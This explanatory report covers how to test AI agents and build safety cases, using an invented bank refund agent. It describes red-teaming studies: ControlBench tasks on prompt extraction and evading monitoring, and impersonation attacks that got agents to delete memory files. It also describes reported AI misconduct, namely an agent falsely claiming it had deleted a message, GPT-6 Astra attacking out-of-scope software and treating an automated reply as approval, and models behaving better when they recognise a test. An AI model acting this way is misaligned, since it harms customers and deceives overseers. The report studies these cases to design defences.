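A stop drill shows whether staff can halt a faulty agent, but not how often the agent makes mistakes or whether the other controls catch them. The payment ledger doesn't show this either, because a month without losses might mean that the agent made few mistakes, or that it made many and the enforcement point blocked them all. The bank should therefore run separate tests of the agent's error rate, the other controls, and the staff's ability to halt the agent.

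| Question (invented example) | Test | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Does the agent do the task reliably? | Run 600 past complaints with known answers, five times each | A wrong charge, amount or refusal |
| Does it stay within scope? | Run 500 complaints that tempt it to overstep, mixed with 500 ordinary ones | The model proposes a forbidden call, even if software blocks it |
| Do the controls work when it doesn't? | Replace the model with a script that makes forbidden calls, then break each control in turn | A forbidden payment goes out, or nobody gets an alert |

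The scope test counts blocked calls as failures because they show how heavily the bank relies on the enforcement point. The test also includes ordinary complaints, to catch an agent that stays within scope by turning away honest customers.

### How small errors add up

If the refund agent gets each of its eight tool calls right 99% of the time, and the errors are independent, it completes 0.99⁸ ≈ 92.3% of requests without an error. The other 7.7%, about 155 requests a day, contain at least one. To reduce that to two requests a day, the agent would have to make no more than about one error per 8,000 calls. Longer tasks contain errors more often, and at the same 99% accuracy per call, a third of 40-call tasks would have at least one.

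Real agents don't follow this formula exactly. An agent that fetches the wrong month's charges may notice that the disputed charge is missing and look again. But if it misreads the complaint at the first step, the next seven steps will probably be wrong too. The bank should measure whole tasks and use the results for single steps to find where they fail.

### Running the same complaint again

An average success rate doesn't show whether an agent fails on the same complaints every time or on different ones. Two measures distinguish these cases. For a given task, pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed.

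| Agent (invented example) | Average success | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails on the same 10% of complaints | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Has a 10% chance of failing on any complaint | 90% | 99.999% | 59% |

The first agent is much easier to manage, because the bank can find out which complaints it fails on and send them to staff. The second may give different answers to two customers with identical claims. A supplier that quotes only pass@5 would make the second agent look nearly perfect. But the refund agent gets only one attempt at each complaint, so its average success rate still determines how many complaints it handles wrongly in a day.

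*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) scores how consistent an agent is across repeated runs of the same task. If p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds, its score is (2p − 1)². An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, while one that approves a valid refund in three runs out of five scores 0.04.

Consistency is one of four dimensions that the Princeton team measures, using twelve metrics. Robustness is how well the agent copes with faults and rewording, predictability is whether its stated confidence matches its results, and safety is how often and how badly it breaks rules. The team ran 15 models five times on each task in two benchmarks: GAIA, which sets general research tasks, and τ-bench, which simulates airline customer service, including refunds.

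Overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Most models performed well when tools failed, but many did worse when given reworded instructions with the same meaning. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. On τ-bench, wrong charges and refunds were the most common type of violation for every model, so a bank should check amounts against its own records whichever model it buys.

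Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall score, because an average can hide a rare disaster. Their safety score has a milder version of the same problem. It multiplies the frequency of violations by their average severity, so an agent that commits minor violations in 4% of tasks scores the same as one that commits the most serious kind in 1%, even though a bank would much prefer the first agent.

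The study is more useful for deciding what to measure than for choosing which model to buy. Earlier researchers had found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the study could use only 26. The team tried one harness per benchmark and relied on a language model to judge violations. The newest models it tested, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are no longer the latest. The bank faces a similar problem to the faulty airline tasks, because its 600 past complaints will include some that a clerk decided wrongly.

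### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose the bank wants to claim that the agent gets fewer than one refund in 1,000 wrong. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n runs in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The bank needs enough runs that an agent with a failure rate of p would pass by luck only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and solving for n gives:

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

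For small p, this is close to 3 ÷ p.

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Clean runs needed | Days of refund traffic | Failures the claim still allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 in 100 | 299 | 0.15 | 20 a day |
| Fewer than 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 | 1.5 | 2 a day |
| Fewer than 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 | 15 | 1 every 5 days |
| Fewer than 1 in 1,000,000 | About 3 million | 1,500 | 1 every 500 days |

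A run counts as clean only if someone has checked it. Checking 30,000 refunds at two minutes each takes 1,000 hours. If the checkers notice only 85% of failures, the test needs about 3,500 runs instead of 3,000. One failure during the test raises the requirement from 3,000 to about 4,700.

The bank also can't keep retesting until the agent passes. An agent that fails an average of once in 1,000 tasks has a 5% chance of passing each 3,000-run test. If the team makes ten small changes that don't lower the failure rate and retests after each one, the chance of at least one pass is 40%. The team should report every attempt, including the failures.

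Testing the claim in the last row would take more than four years of traffic, so testing can't realistically support it. If a single mistake would be that serious, such as the agent raising its own refund limit, the bank should block the action in software outside the model. Fixed rules give the same answer to the same input, so a few hundred well-chosen cases can test the rules far more thoroughly than the same number could test a model.

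The formula assumes that the runs are independent. The bank's reliability test has 3,000 runs but only 600 different complaints. If the agent always gives the same answer to the same complaint, the other 2,400 runs add no information, and a test with no failures supports only a claim of fewer than 1 failure in 200. Failures in service also come in clusters. One badly written refund rule can produce 300 wrong refunds in a day after weeks with none.

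It also assumes that conditions stay the same, but they can start to drift the day after the test. Attackers are a bigger problem because they don't choose complaints at random. An attacker may spend a week looking for the one wording that works, and thirty thousand clean runs with honest customers provide very little evidence of how the agent will respond to it.

Counting failures also ignores their severity. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that results depend on the choice of tasks and judge, and that most agent failures are harmless but a few are catastrophic. The bank should therefore set a separate limit for each kind of failure, since leaking one account history every five days would be far more serious than sending a £60 refund to the wrong customer just as often.

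### ControlBench

Ordinary complaints rarely give an agent a reason to exceed its scope, so a scope test must include tasks that do. ControlBench, the test by Li and colleagues, has 900 such tasks, 150 in each of six categories: keeping unauthorised access to a system, tampering with software that others install, running commands without authority, extracting hidden prompts, evading rules or monitoring, and gathering information about internal systems. Each task combines an objective with a restriction, and the agent fails if it makes real progress towards what the restriction forbids.

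A language model generated candidate tasks using known methods of manipulating models. A model then filtered them, and people revised and selected the final set. The researchers ran the tasks with GPT-5.2 on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a model to tools, memory and messaging. Each agent worked in an isolated container containing fake passwords and keys.

They compared three set-ups. The first had no added control. The second used SafeSkills, which are publicly available safety instructions for OpenClaw agents. The third used AutoSkills, which selects suitable instructions for each task and writes new ones after failures.

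| Failure rate | No added control | SafeSkills | AutoSkills |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 900 tasks | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Gathering internal information | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Keeping unauthorised access | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.72 |

The rate for extracting hidden prompts stayed between 0.60 and 0.63 in all three set-ups. These figures imply an average for the other three categories of roughly 0.50 without added control and a little over 0.40 with either kind of skill. In many failures, the agent acknowledged the restriction, added cautious language and kept pursuing the forbidden goal in another way.

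Even the small improvement is uncertain. The agent without added control had 900 seconds per session and up to eight retries, while the other two had 600 seconds and five retries. Less time and fewer attempts alone could have reduced failures. Li and colleagues nevertheless attribute the differences to the skills.

One language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, judged every run. It received the full trajectory, including tool calls, and could mark a run as harmful even if the agent's last message was a refusal. Using the full trajectory is better than judging the last message alone, but Li and colleagues report no comparison with human verdicts. Harmful tasks can also be hard to distinguish from ordinary work. One published example asks the agent to read system messages to diagnose a driver conflict, which an administrator might legitimately want. If many of the information-gathering tasks are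 like this, the 0.93 is hard to interpret.

ControlBench also doesn't measure whether the agent can still do ordinary work. Li and colleagues include usefulness in their definition of controllability, but an agent that refused every request would get a perfect score on their test. The bank's 500 ordinary complaints are meant to measure this.

ControlBench's main limitation is that both kinds of skill are text that the model reads. It did not test an enforcement point that blocks tool calls, so its results can't show how well outside control works. They do support the earlier argument that a rule in the prompt enforces nothing. The results are a poor guide to how often an agent fails in normal service, because the researchers chose the tasks to provoke failure. GPT-5.2 is also several releases old, though a newer model won't necessarily stay within scope more often.

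A bank could improve on this design by adding a fourth set-up with its enforcement point switched on, and recording both what the model proposes and what actually happens. If the refund agent proposed forbidden calls in 40 of the 500 tempting complaints and none went through, the model would need improvement, but the enforcement point would have worked.

### Two weeks of attacks on live agents

A fixed list of tasks can't include attacks that its designers didn't think of. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six OpenClaw agents email accounts, storage, access to the chat service Discord and the ability to run commands on their own machines. Two agents used Claude Opus 4.6 and four used Kimi K2.5, an openly available model. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them fail. The paper details eleven cases, one of which happened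 after the two weeks.

Several would matter to a bank:

- An agent refused to reveal a Social Security number in an email, but forwarded the whole email, number included, when a stranger asked for that instead.
- A researcher changed their display name to that of an agent's owner. The agent detected this in the channel where they had been talking, but accepted the false name in a new private channel and deleted its own memory and instruction files on request.
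- An agent without a tool for deleting emails reset its email program and reported that it had deleted a secret message. The message was still on the server.
- Two agents that a researcher had told to answer each other kept going for at least nine days.

The email reset shows why the bank must grade its tests from the ledger and account records. If it graded them from the agent's final message, an agent that falsely reported a refund as paid would pass. The impersonation shows that a tester should repeat an attack in a fresh session, where the agent has no record of refusing it.

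Other attacks failed. Agents rejected instructions hidden in encoded text and in images, and one refused more than 14 variations on fake administrator commands. But several researchers failed to impersonate the owner before one succeeded, so an attack that fails a few times may still work for someone more persistent.

Shapira and colleagues say they wanted to show that such failures happen, not to estimate how often. Their cases therefore can't be used to calculate a failure rate, although Marín and Chaudhary use them as evidence of how soon agents break their limits. The agents in these cases also had unrestricted access to their machines and could rewrite their own instructions. The refund agent has neither ability, so a bank should treat the cases as ideas for its own tests, not as a forecast.

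### GPT-6 Astra and the limits of scope

In September 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that GPT-6 Astra had gone out of scope more often than its predecessors. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), AISI tested the model before its public release, in a simulated security exercise that touched no real systems. GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on software outside the exercise's scope in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. It still occasionally completed such an attack after AISI clarified in the instructions what was in scope.

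These figures count only completed attacks, so they combine willingness with ability. GPT-5.5 may have stayed in scope, or it may have tried to leave it and failed. AISI had also switched off the safeguards that OpenAI designed to block this behaviour. For both reasons, the rates don't predict how the released product would behave, much less a refund agent. They do show that a bank can't assume a more capable model will respect its limits better, so it should repeat its scope test whenever it changes models.

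GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The refund agent could make the same mistake if the approval queue sent an out-of-office message. The bank should test for this by having the queue return a vague automatic reply to a £300 refund request. The refund should stay on hold until a named person decides.

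OpenAI then held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September 2026 that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, and that OpenAI had shelved a public release planned for October. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* links the suspended launch to the concern that existing protections might not be enough for future models. By December, AISI had tested a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

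The decision is a useful precedent because the company had a strong commercial reason to release the model and still held it back for failing to stay in scope. A bank that wants to do the same should write down its pass mark before testing, because a team that has already seen the agent overstep in 3% of cases will be tempted to decide that 5% is acceptable.

### Breaking things on purpose

A well-behaved agent rarely tests its controls. If the model proposes a forbidden payment once in 5,000 requests, the enforcement point may get only one real test every two or three days. The bank can get more evidence in an afternoon by replacing the model with a script that proposes only forbidden payments, whether too large, to the wrong account, or for a charge the bank has already refunded. The bank should run the script against a test ledger.

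Fault injection means deliberately breaking part of a system to see how the rest responds. Rabanser and colleagues made each tool call fail with 20% probability to see whether the agents could still finish their tasks. The bank should inject faults into its controls as well as its tools.

| Fault (invented example) | Correct response |
|---|---|
| The enforcement point crashes | Refunds stop |
| The log store rejects new entries | Refunds stop |
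| The payment system pays, but its reply gets lost | The customer gets one refund, even if the agent tries again |
| Someone presents a payment token twice | The payment system refuses the second request |
| The monitor's model stops responding | Someone on duty gets an alert within minutes |

The lost reply is especially important to test because it can happen in normal operation, and a test that only switches the payment system off would never reveal a double payment.

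Controls that pass tests separately can still fail in combination. In July 2025, testers from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation examined ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that they found two software vulnerabilities that at first seemed useless to an attacker because of other protections. The testers then combined these with an attack that hijacked the agent through its inputs, which worked about half the time. The bank should therefore have outsiders attack the whole system and allow them to combine weaknesses.

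Testing the agent and its controls separately can save many test runs if the bank combines the results carefully. Suppose a second model checks each refund before payment. After 3,000 clean runs, the bank can claim that the agent makes fewer than one mistake in 1,000. If the checker then catches 29 planted mistakes in a row, the bank can claim that it misses fewer than one in ten. Multiplying the two rates gives fewer than one wrong refund in 10,000. Testing that directly would take 30,000 runs, about ten times as many. The bank's confidence that both claims hold is about 90%, somewhat lower than its confidence in either one alone.

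The multiplication is valid only if the checker catches real mistakes as often as planted ones, so the planted mistakes should be ones the agent has actually made.

The test environment can also be faulty. Help Net Security reports that in AISI's exercise with GPT-6.2 Astra, a wrongly configured router let the model reach protected parts of a simulated company network without first breaking into the outer machines. This made the exercise easier than its designers had intended, as AISI disclosed. An error in the bank's test environment could also make the results look better than they should. If the test accounts held no money, every forbidden payment would fail for lack of funds, and the enforcement point would appear to work even if it didn't. A tester should first switch the control off and confirm that the forbidden payment then succeeds.

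### Shadow running and staged release

In shadow running, the agent receives real complaints and proposes refunds, but staff still make every decision and every payment. Software compares the agent's proposals with the staff's decisions. If they disagree on 3% of the bank's 2,000 daily complaints, someone has to examine 60 cases a day, which takes two hours at two minutes each. In 15 days the bank would have 30,000 comparisons without risking any money.

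Agreement between the agent and a clerk doesn't prove that the agent is right, because both could follow the same bad rule and pay the same gang. Shadow running also can't test what happens after a payment. The bank sends no confirmation, so no customer can reply to one, and the agent's last steps depend on a simulated reply from the payment system.

The bank can learn about those steps through a staged release, in which the agent takes over a growing share of the work.

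| Stage (invented example) | Refunds the agent pays each day | Length | Runs at this stage | Money at risk each day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | None | 15 days | 30,000 | None |
| 5% of customers | 100 | 30 days | 3,000 | £6,000 |
| 25% of customers | 500 | 20 days | 10,000 | £30,000 |
| All customers | 2,000 | Ongoing | 2,000 a day | £120,000 |

The 5% stage lasts 30 days because that gives 3,000 checked refunds, enough to support a claim of fewer than one failure in 1,000. Managers who want to move faster should know that a week would give only 700, enough to support a claim of fewer than about one in 230.

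The bank should choose customers for the trial at random. If it starts with simple complaints because they seem safer, the results won't apply to difficult ones. Even a trial with a random 5% of customers understates the danger from fraud. A gang has little reason to study an agent that handles 100 refunds a day, and may arrive only after the full release, so the bank also has to test the agent with hostile complaints.

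An agent should move to the next stage based on its results, not a schedule. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations require minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent leaves its pilot, and stricter ones for agents that act without human review. Qi and colleagues recommend that release decisions also consider how the agent worked, including how often it broke a constraint. If the refund agent paid the right amount 3,000 times but tried to open other customers' accounts in 15 of those cases, it would still pass a test that checked only outcomes. The bank should also decide in advance which events will return the agent to the previous stage, such as one payment to the wrong person.

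### When the model recognises the test

All these tests assume that the agent will behave in deployment as it did in testing. AISI regards this as the main limitation of its GPT-6 Astra results, because the model may have behaved differently after noticing signs that its environment was simulated. A model might attack more freely if it believes the targets are fake, or behave better if it believes it is being evaluated. Based on the transcripts and earlier incidents, AISI judges it possible that the model would attempt the same behaviour outside a simulation.

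The bank's worry is that the agent may behave better when it knows it is being tested. Suppose the refund agent recognises nine tests in ten and never oversteps in those. Only 300 of 3,000 clean runs are then evidence of how it behaves in service, so the bank can claim only that it fails less than once in 100 runs, rather than less than once in 1,000. If the agent recognises every test, no number of clean runs is enough. The bank can't directly measure what share of tests the agent recognises. It can search the agent's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

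More realistic tests make it harder for the agent to tell that it is being tested. Complaints about "Test Customer 1" and a £100.00 charge at "Example Shop" are obviously artificial, whereas shadow running uses real complaints and gives the agent far fewer clues. The test with the scripted payments avoids the problem because it involves no model, which is another reason to put the most serious limits in ordinary software.

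The bank can also compare test results with live results. Suppose the enforcement point blocks 12 forbidden proposals in a month of 60,000 live requests, or one in 5,000. At that rate, 30,000 test runs should have produced about six. If they produced none, it is very unlikely to be luck. Either the test complaints were easier than real ones or the agent behaves differently when tested, and the bank should stop relying on the clean runs until it knows which.

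## Building a safety case

A safety case sets out how separate results together support the conclusion that an agent is safe enough to use, so that anyone who doubts that conclusion can find the step they disagree with. A bank that has tested its agent and drilled its staff, for example, has records of clean runs, blocked payments and how long it took to stop the agent, but none of these alone shows that the agent is safe enough.

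### Where safety cases come from

Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). A nuclear plant needs a licence, and the standard licence conditions require its operator to produce and maintain an adequate safety case.

Other industries often adopted safety cases after disasters. *Safety Cases* (Wilkinson, 2002) traces the chemical industry's version partly to a 1974 explosion at Flixborough that killed 28 people and to the 1976 accident at Seveso in Italy. After the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people on a North Sea oil platform in 1988, a public inquiry made 106 recommendations. The first, quoted in *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (Thompson and Taylor, 2018), was that operators should have to submit a safety case for each installation. Britain extended the requirement to railways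 in 1994 and to military aircraft in 2002.

A conventional safety rule prescribes a particular precaution, such as testing every safety device on a power press before anyone uses it. Under a safety-case system, the operator instead works out what could go wrong, chooses the precautions and argues that they reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. An independent regulator challenges the argument and can forbid the activity. In the British system that Wilkinson describes, once the regulator has accepted the case, the operator commits an offence if it runs the installation in a way that departs from it.

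Wilkinson, who worked on offshore safety for the Australian government, thinks preparing a safety case does more good than the finished document. While preparing its case, one oil company discovered that long stretches of its pressure-relief pipework had no emergency shutdown valves, and it spent about £6 million on changes.

### The parts of a case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists four components: objectives, arguments, evidence, and the scope within which the case holds. It also helps to write down the assumptions and the defeaters (reasons the argument might fail).

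For the bank's limit on how fast the refund agent can spend, the claim is that refunds paid without a person's approval never exceed £1,500 in any ten minutes. The context is the live payment system with its current settings. The argument is that every refund goes through the payment system, which adds the amount to a running total before paying. The evidence is a test in which a script tried to pay refunds faster than the limit allows, and failed. The bank assumes that the test system has the same settings as the live one. One defeater would be a way to pay customers without adding to the total, such as goodwill credits.

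People sometimes leave out the argument that links evidence to a claim because the link seems obvious. Feakins and colleagues found this omission in a published template for frontier AI, which goes straight from evidence to the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks. A reader needs to know why the tests used as evidence would have revealed such an attack.

Engineers often draw a safety case as a diagram, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom, but a table is enough for the refund agent.

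### A case for the refund agent

In this invented example, the bank's top claim is that on at least 99 days in 100, the agent pays out no more than £5,000 in unauthorised refunds. The bank wants 95% confidence in this claim, which covers the 1,900 or so refunds a day that the agent pays without approval. The 100 larger refunds need a separate case because their safety depends mainly on the reviewers.

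The bank should count as "unauthorised" every refund it didn't owe, including those it paid because of a badly written rule. If the term covered only refunds that break the written rules, it would leave out those paid to the gang with its new accounts.

The bank then divides the £5,000 into three parts: £500 for ordinary mistakes, £3,000 for losses that a fault or fraud may cause before an alert, and £1,500 for payments the agent may still make before staff stop it.

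| Claim (invented example) | Evidence | Main defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability: the agent gets fewer than 1 in 1,000 ordinary refunds wrong | 4,600 checked refunds without a mistake | The mix of complaints changes |
| Permissions: the agent can pay only the account that was charged, and no more than £200 without approval | Scripted attempts to pay other accounts and larger sums | Another function also pays out money |
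| Enforcement: unapproved refunds never exceed £1,500 in ten minutes | Scripted bursts of refunds from many copies of the agent at once | Staff raise the cap for a busy day and forget to lower it |
| **Detection (the weakest link):** monitors raise a severe alert before a fault or fraud has cost £3,000 | Planted faults and frauds, with the loss at the time of each alert | A fraud unlike any that the bank has planted |
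| Stopping: refunds stop within six minutes of the alert | Unannounced drills, timed from the payment ledger | The duty officer dismisses a real alert as false |

The last £1,500 comes from the cap, since six minutes fit inside one ten-minute period. The £500 should be enough on nearly all days, because the agent averages fewer than two mistakes a day and its unapproved refunds average £42.

With 95% confidence in each of the five claims, the bank's confidence that all of them hold could be as low as 75%. With 99% in each, it is at least 95%, even if the errors are related. The table therefore requires 4,600 clean refunds, which give 99% confidence, instead of 3,000, which would give 95%.

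The bank also has to estimate how often serious trouble starts. Suppose its records suggest that a fault or fraud big enough to cost £5,000 begins on no more than one day in ten. If monitors and staff together contain more than nine in ten of these, losses exceed the limit on fewer than one day in 100. To support that containment rate with 99% confidence, the bank needs its staff to stop 44 planted faults in a row in time. At one a week, this takes ten months.

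Detection is the weakest part of the case because it has to cover events that nobody has specified. If the gang spreads 300 claims of £90 over a day, it takes an average of only £188 every ten minutes, so it probably won't trigger the cap. The monitors would have to raise an alert by the 33rd claim. The bank can simulate a gang like this one in its tests, but the next gang will probably do something different. Holding refunds to new accounts for a day might be a better remedy because it gives the monitors more time. Writing the case is useful partly because it shows where such a change would help most.

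The case also has a gap that more testing would not fill. A gang that took £2,900 a day would stay within the daily limit but cost the bank more than £1 million a year. The bank should add a monthly limit and support it with separate evidence.

### Why miss rates can't simply be multiplied

Suppose the bank adds a second monitor, and each of the two misses 10% of planted frauds. It is tempting to multiply the rates and claim that only 1% get past both. The correct calculation is:

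P(both miss) = P(the first misses) × P(the second misses what the first missed)

The second factor is 10% only if the monitors' failures are independent. If the second monitor misses everything the first one misses, the two together still miss 10%, the same as the first alone.

One shared cause can be enough. Suppose both monitors get the age of each account from the same customer database, and errors there hide 5% of frauds from both. Each monitor then misses about 5.3% of the other frauds, which brings its total to 10%. The share that both miss is:

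0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053² ≈ 5.3%

This is more than five times the figure the bank would get by multiplying. A third monitor that used the same database would reduce it only to 5.0%, whereas multiplying would give 0.1%.

In Anthropic's experiment with approval prompts, the paid testers and the classifier also tended to miss the same dangerous commands. The testers refused only about 5% of those the classifier had missed, well below their overall refusal rate.

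Some problems can defeat several safeguards in the refund agent's safety case at once. If a card processor sends false duplicate charges, the permissions, the enforcement point and the monitors may all treat them as real. The spending cap still works because it depends only on the total amount refunded. A stolen administrator login could defeat the cap too, if that login can both raise the cap and silence alerts.

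OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes four layers of protection intended to reduce dependence on any one safeguard. Reducing that dependence is a good reason to have several layers, but it doesn't show how much safer they make the system together, because one change could weaken more than one safeguard. For example, OpenAI notes that a model is easier to monitor if it writes down its intention to cheat. If a model stopped doing so, both live monitoring and any alignment test that relies on its written reasoning could become less effective.

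The bank should therefore test the second monitor on the frauds that the first one missed. If the first monitor misses 100 of 1,000 planted frauds and the second misses 40 of those 100, together they miss 4%. The test with the 44 planted faults doesn't assume independence either, because it tests monitors and staff together.

### Inability, containment and trust

Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, can make three main arguments that a model is safe: it lacks the ability to do serious harm, safeguards contain it, or it can be trusted not to use its abilities for harm. *Safety cases for frontier AI* suggests using the last two for systems with much more dangerous capabilities.

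An inability argument rests on tests in which the model tries to do something dangerous and fails. It is the simplest kind of argument, but it may not hold for the next model. By August 2026 OpenAI had early evidence that its Astra model might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its own safety framework, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The model may also have failed because the testers didn't bring out its full ability.

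The argument that a model is contained rests on evidence from testing the safeguards with attacks. OpenAI says the Hugging Face attack showed that it shouldn't rely on sandboxing alone. It now considers training frontier models without live internet access to be responsible, and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. A sandbox that holds one model may not hold a more capable one, so the developer has to keep repeating the attacks.

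Trust is the hardest to establish, because the developer needs evidence of how the model will behave in situations where nobody has tested it. The model may also recognise the tests and behave differently during them.

The bank should rely mainly on containment. The refund agent has one job and a few tools, so the bank can test every route by which it pays out money. The bank can also block an action, however capable the model, by removing the tool or permission it requires. The bank has little basis to argue that the model is trustworthy, because it can't inspect the training and the supplier may change the model.

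A developer needs all three arguments, in proportions that change over time. OpenAI says that it relies more on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when alignment is less certain, and that alignment and system-level controls become more important as models gain broader access. This makes sense for a company that can't control every permission because its models do thousands of different jobs on other people's computers.

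The developer's safety case can't replace the bank's, because the two cover different risks. In one influential framework, Clymer and colleagues define catastrophe as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. The refund agent could lose its entire £120,000 a day without casting doubt on a safety case that uses that definition.

### Safety cases for frontier models

AISI, the British institute that tested GPT-6 Astra, began a research programme on safety cases in 2024. Feakins and colleagues report that its researchers have since written sketches and templates, including an argument that a model is unable to carry out cyberattacks and a sketch of a containment case. These show what a safety case might look like but don't establish that any particular model is safe.

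Feakins and colleagues, who come from the older field of safety engineering, think that AISI and others have borrowed the term "safety case" without enough of the method. They mainly object that most of this work focuses on the decision to release a finished model. Aircraft engines, by comparison, are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and testing is only one step. This is a fair criticism of a developer that controls the training. A bank that buys a finished model can't take this approach to the model itself, but it can take it to the harness, tools and permissions it designs.

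OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, addresses part of this complaint. It calls on developers to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its attempts at tasks. OpenAI says the documents should ideally be full safety cases, but treats this as an aspiration because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

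The documentation would cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes the review procedure. Someone from outside the training team looks for weaknesses in the argument, assesses the risk independently and writes a "dissent report", to which the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If nobody answers a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. OpenAI also wants a plan ready for pausing every affected run if a new flaw undermines the case.

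The individual vetoes are probably the strongest part, because one doubtful executive can stop a run that all the others support. But the executives all work for a company that loses money when training stops. The guidelines also don't cover internal or external deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, doubts that the proposal would be enough, but thinks that fully implementing it would be a very large improvement.

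OpenAI said by 18 November that it had introduced safety cases. Its proposals reported on 1 December called for all developers to show adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to cross an agreed capability threshold. OpenAI did not say how this would be enforced.

### Keeping the case current

The Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) provides for periodic reviews of a safety case. A yearly review may suit an aircraft, but a supplier could replace the refund agent's model several times between reviews. The bank should therefore record what each piece of evidence depends on, so it knows which parts of the case to reopen after each change.

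If the model changes, the scripted tests of the permissions and the cap still count, because they didn't involve a model. The bank has to repeat the 4,600 checked refunds. It also has to repeat the planted faults if the monitor reads the model's output. If the agent gains a new tool, the bank has to repeat the permission and enforcement tests, even if the model is the same.

A change in how the agent is used can undermine the safety case even if the agent stays the same. Suppose the bank raises the ten-minute cap from £1,500 to £2,250 for the Christmas rush. Up to £2,250 could now go out after an alert, so the monitors have to alert by the time £2,250 has gone out, instead of £3,000. A fault that ran steadily just under the cap would reach that point in 10 minutes instead of 20. Drills in which the alert came after 15 minutes would no longer support the claim.

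The bank should also decide in advance which monitored figures reopen the case.

| Monitored figure (invented example) | Reopen the case if | What is in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes in the daily sample of 95 refunds | Six or more in 20 working days, when the case allows about two | Reliability |
| Payments that the permissions forbid | One reaches the ledger | Permissions |
| Unapproved refunds in any ten minutes | More than £1,500 | Enforcement |
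| Loss at the time of the alert, real or planted | £3,000 or more | Detection |
| Time from alert to last refund | More than six minutes | Stopping |
| Faults and frauds big enough to cost £5,000 | Seven or more days in 30, when the case assumes three | How often trouble starts |

The bank can sometimes reopen the case without stopping the agent. If staff take seven minutes in one drill, the bank can investigate while refunds continue. But if a forbidden payment reaches the ledger, software outside the model has failed, and the bank should stop refunds until it knows why.

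### The Nimrod Review and the problem of paperwork

On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had most likely overflowed during air-to-air refuelling and ignited on a hot duct. The aircraft's safety case had taken nearly four years to prepare and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

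*The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry into the loss of RAF Nimrod XV230, concludes that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss (executive summary, reproduced in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*). BAE Systems, which did most of the work on the safety case, left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", including the danger from the hot duct. It didn't tell its customer how many remained. The Ministry of Defence's own team later rated the hot duct danger as tolerable. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off BAE's work without reading its reports.

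Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports existing beliefs. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) adds that the engineers and aircrew who worked with the Nimrod had no part in writing the case, and few knew it existed. A bank would repeat these mistakes if it bought a finished case from the agent's supplier, or took six months without an incident as proof that the agent was safe.

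The problem extends beyond one aircraft. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) finds many more examples of ineffective use than of good practice. Even in the nuclear industry, the *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) recommends that safety cases again become documents for operators to use, instead of paperwork for the regulator's approval.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objects that safety cases would harm how developers think, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case does collect evidence of risk, throughout development. That is how people should write a safety case, but the people who wrote the Nimrod's did not do it that way. Ibrahim Habli, one of the three who wrote the reply, had discussed in an earlier paper, *Safety Cases*, how researchers might find out whether the method works.

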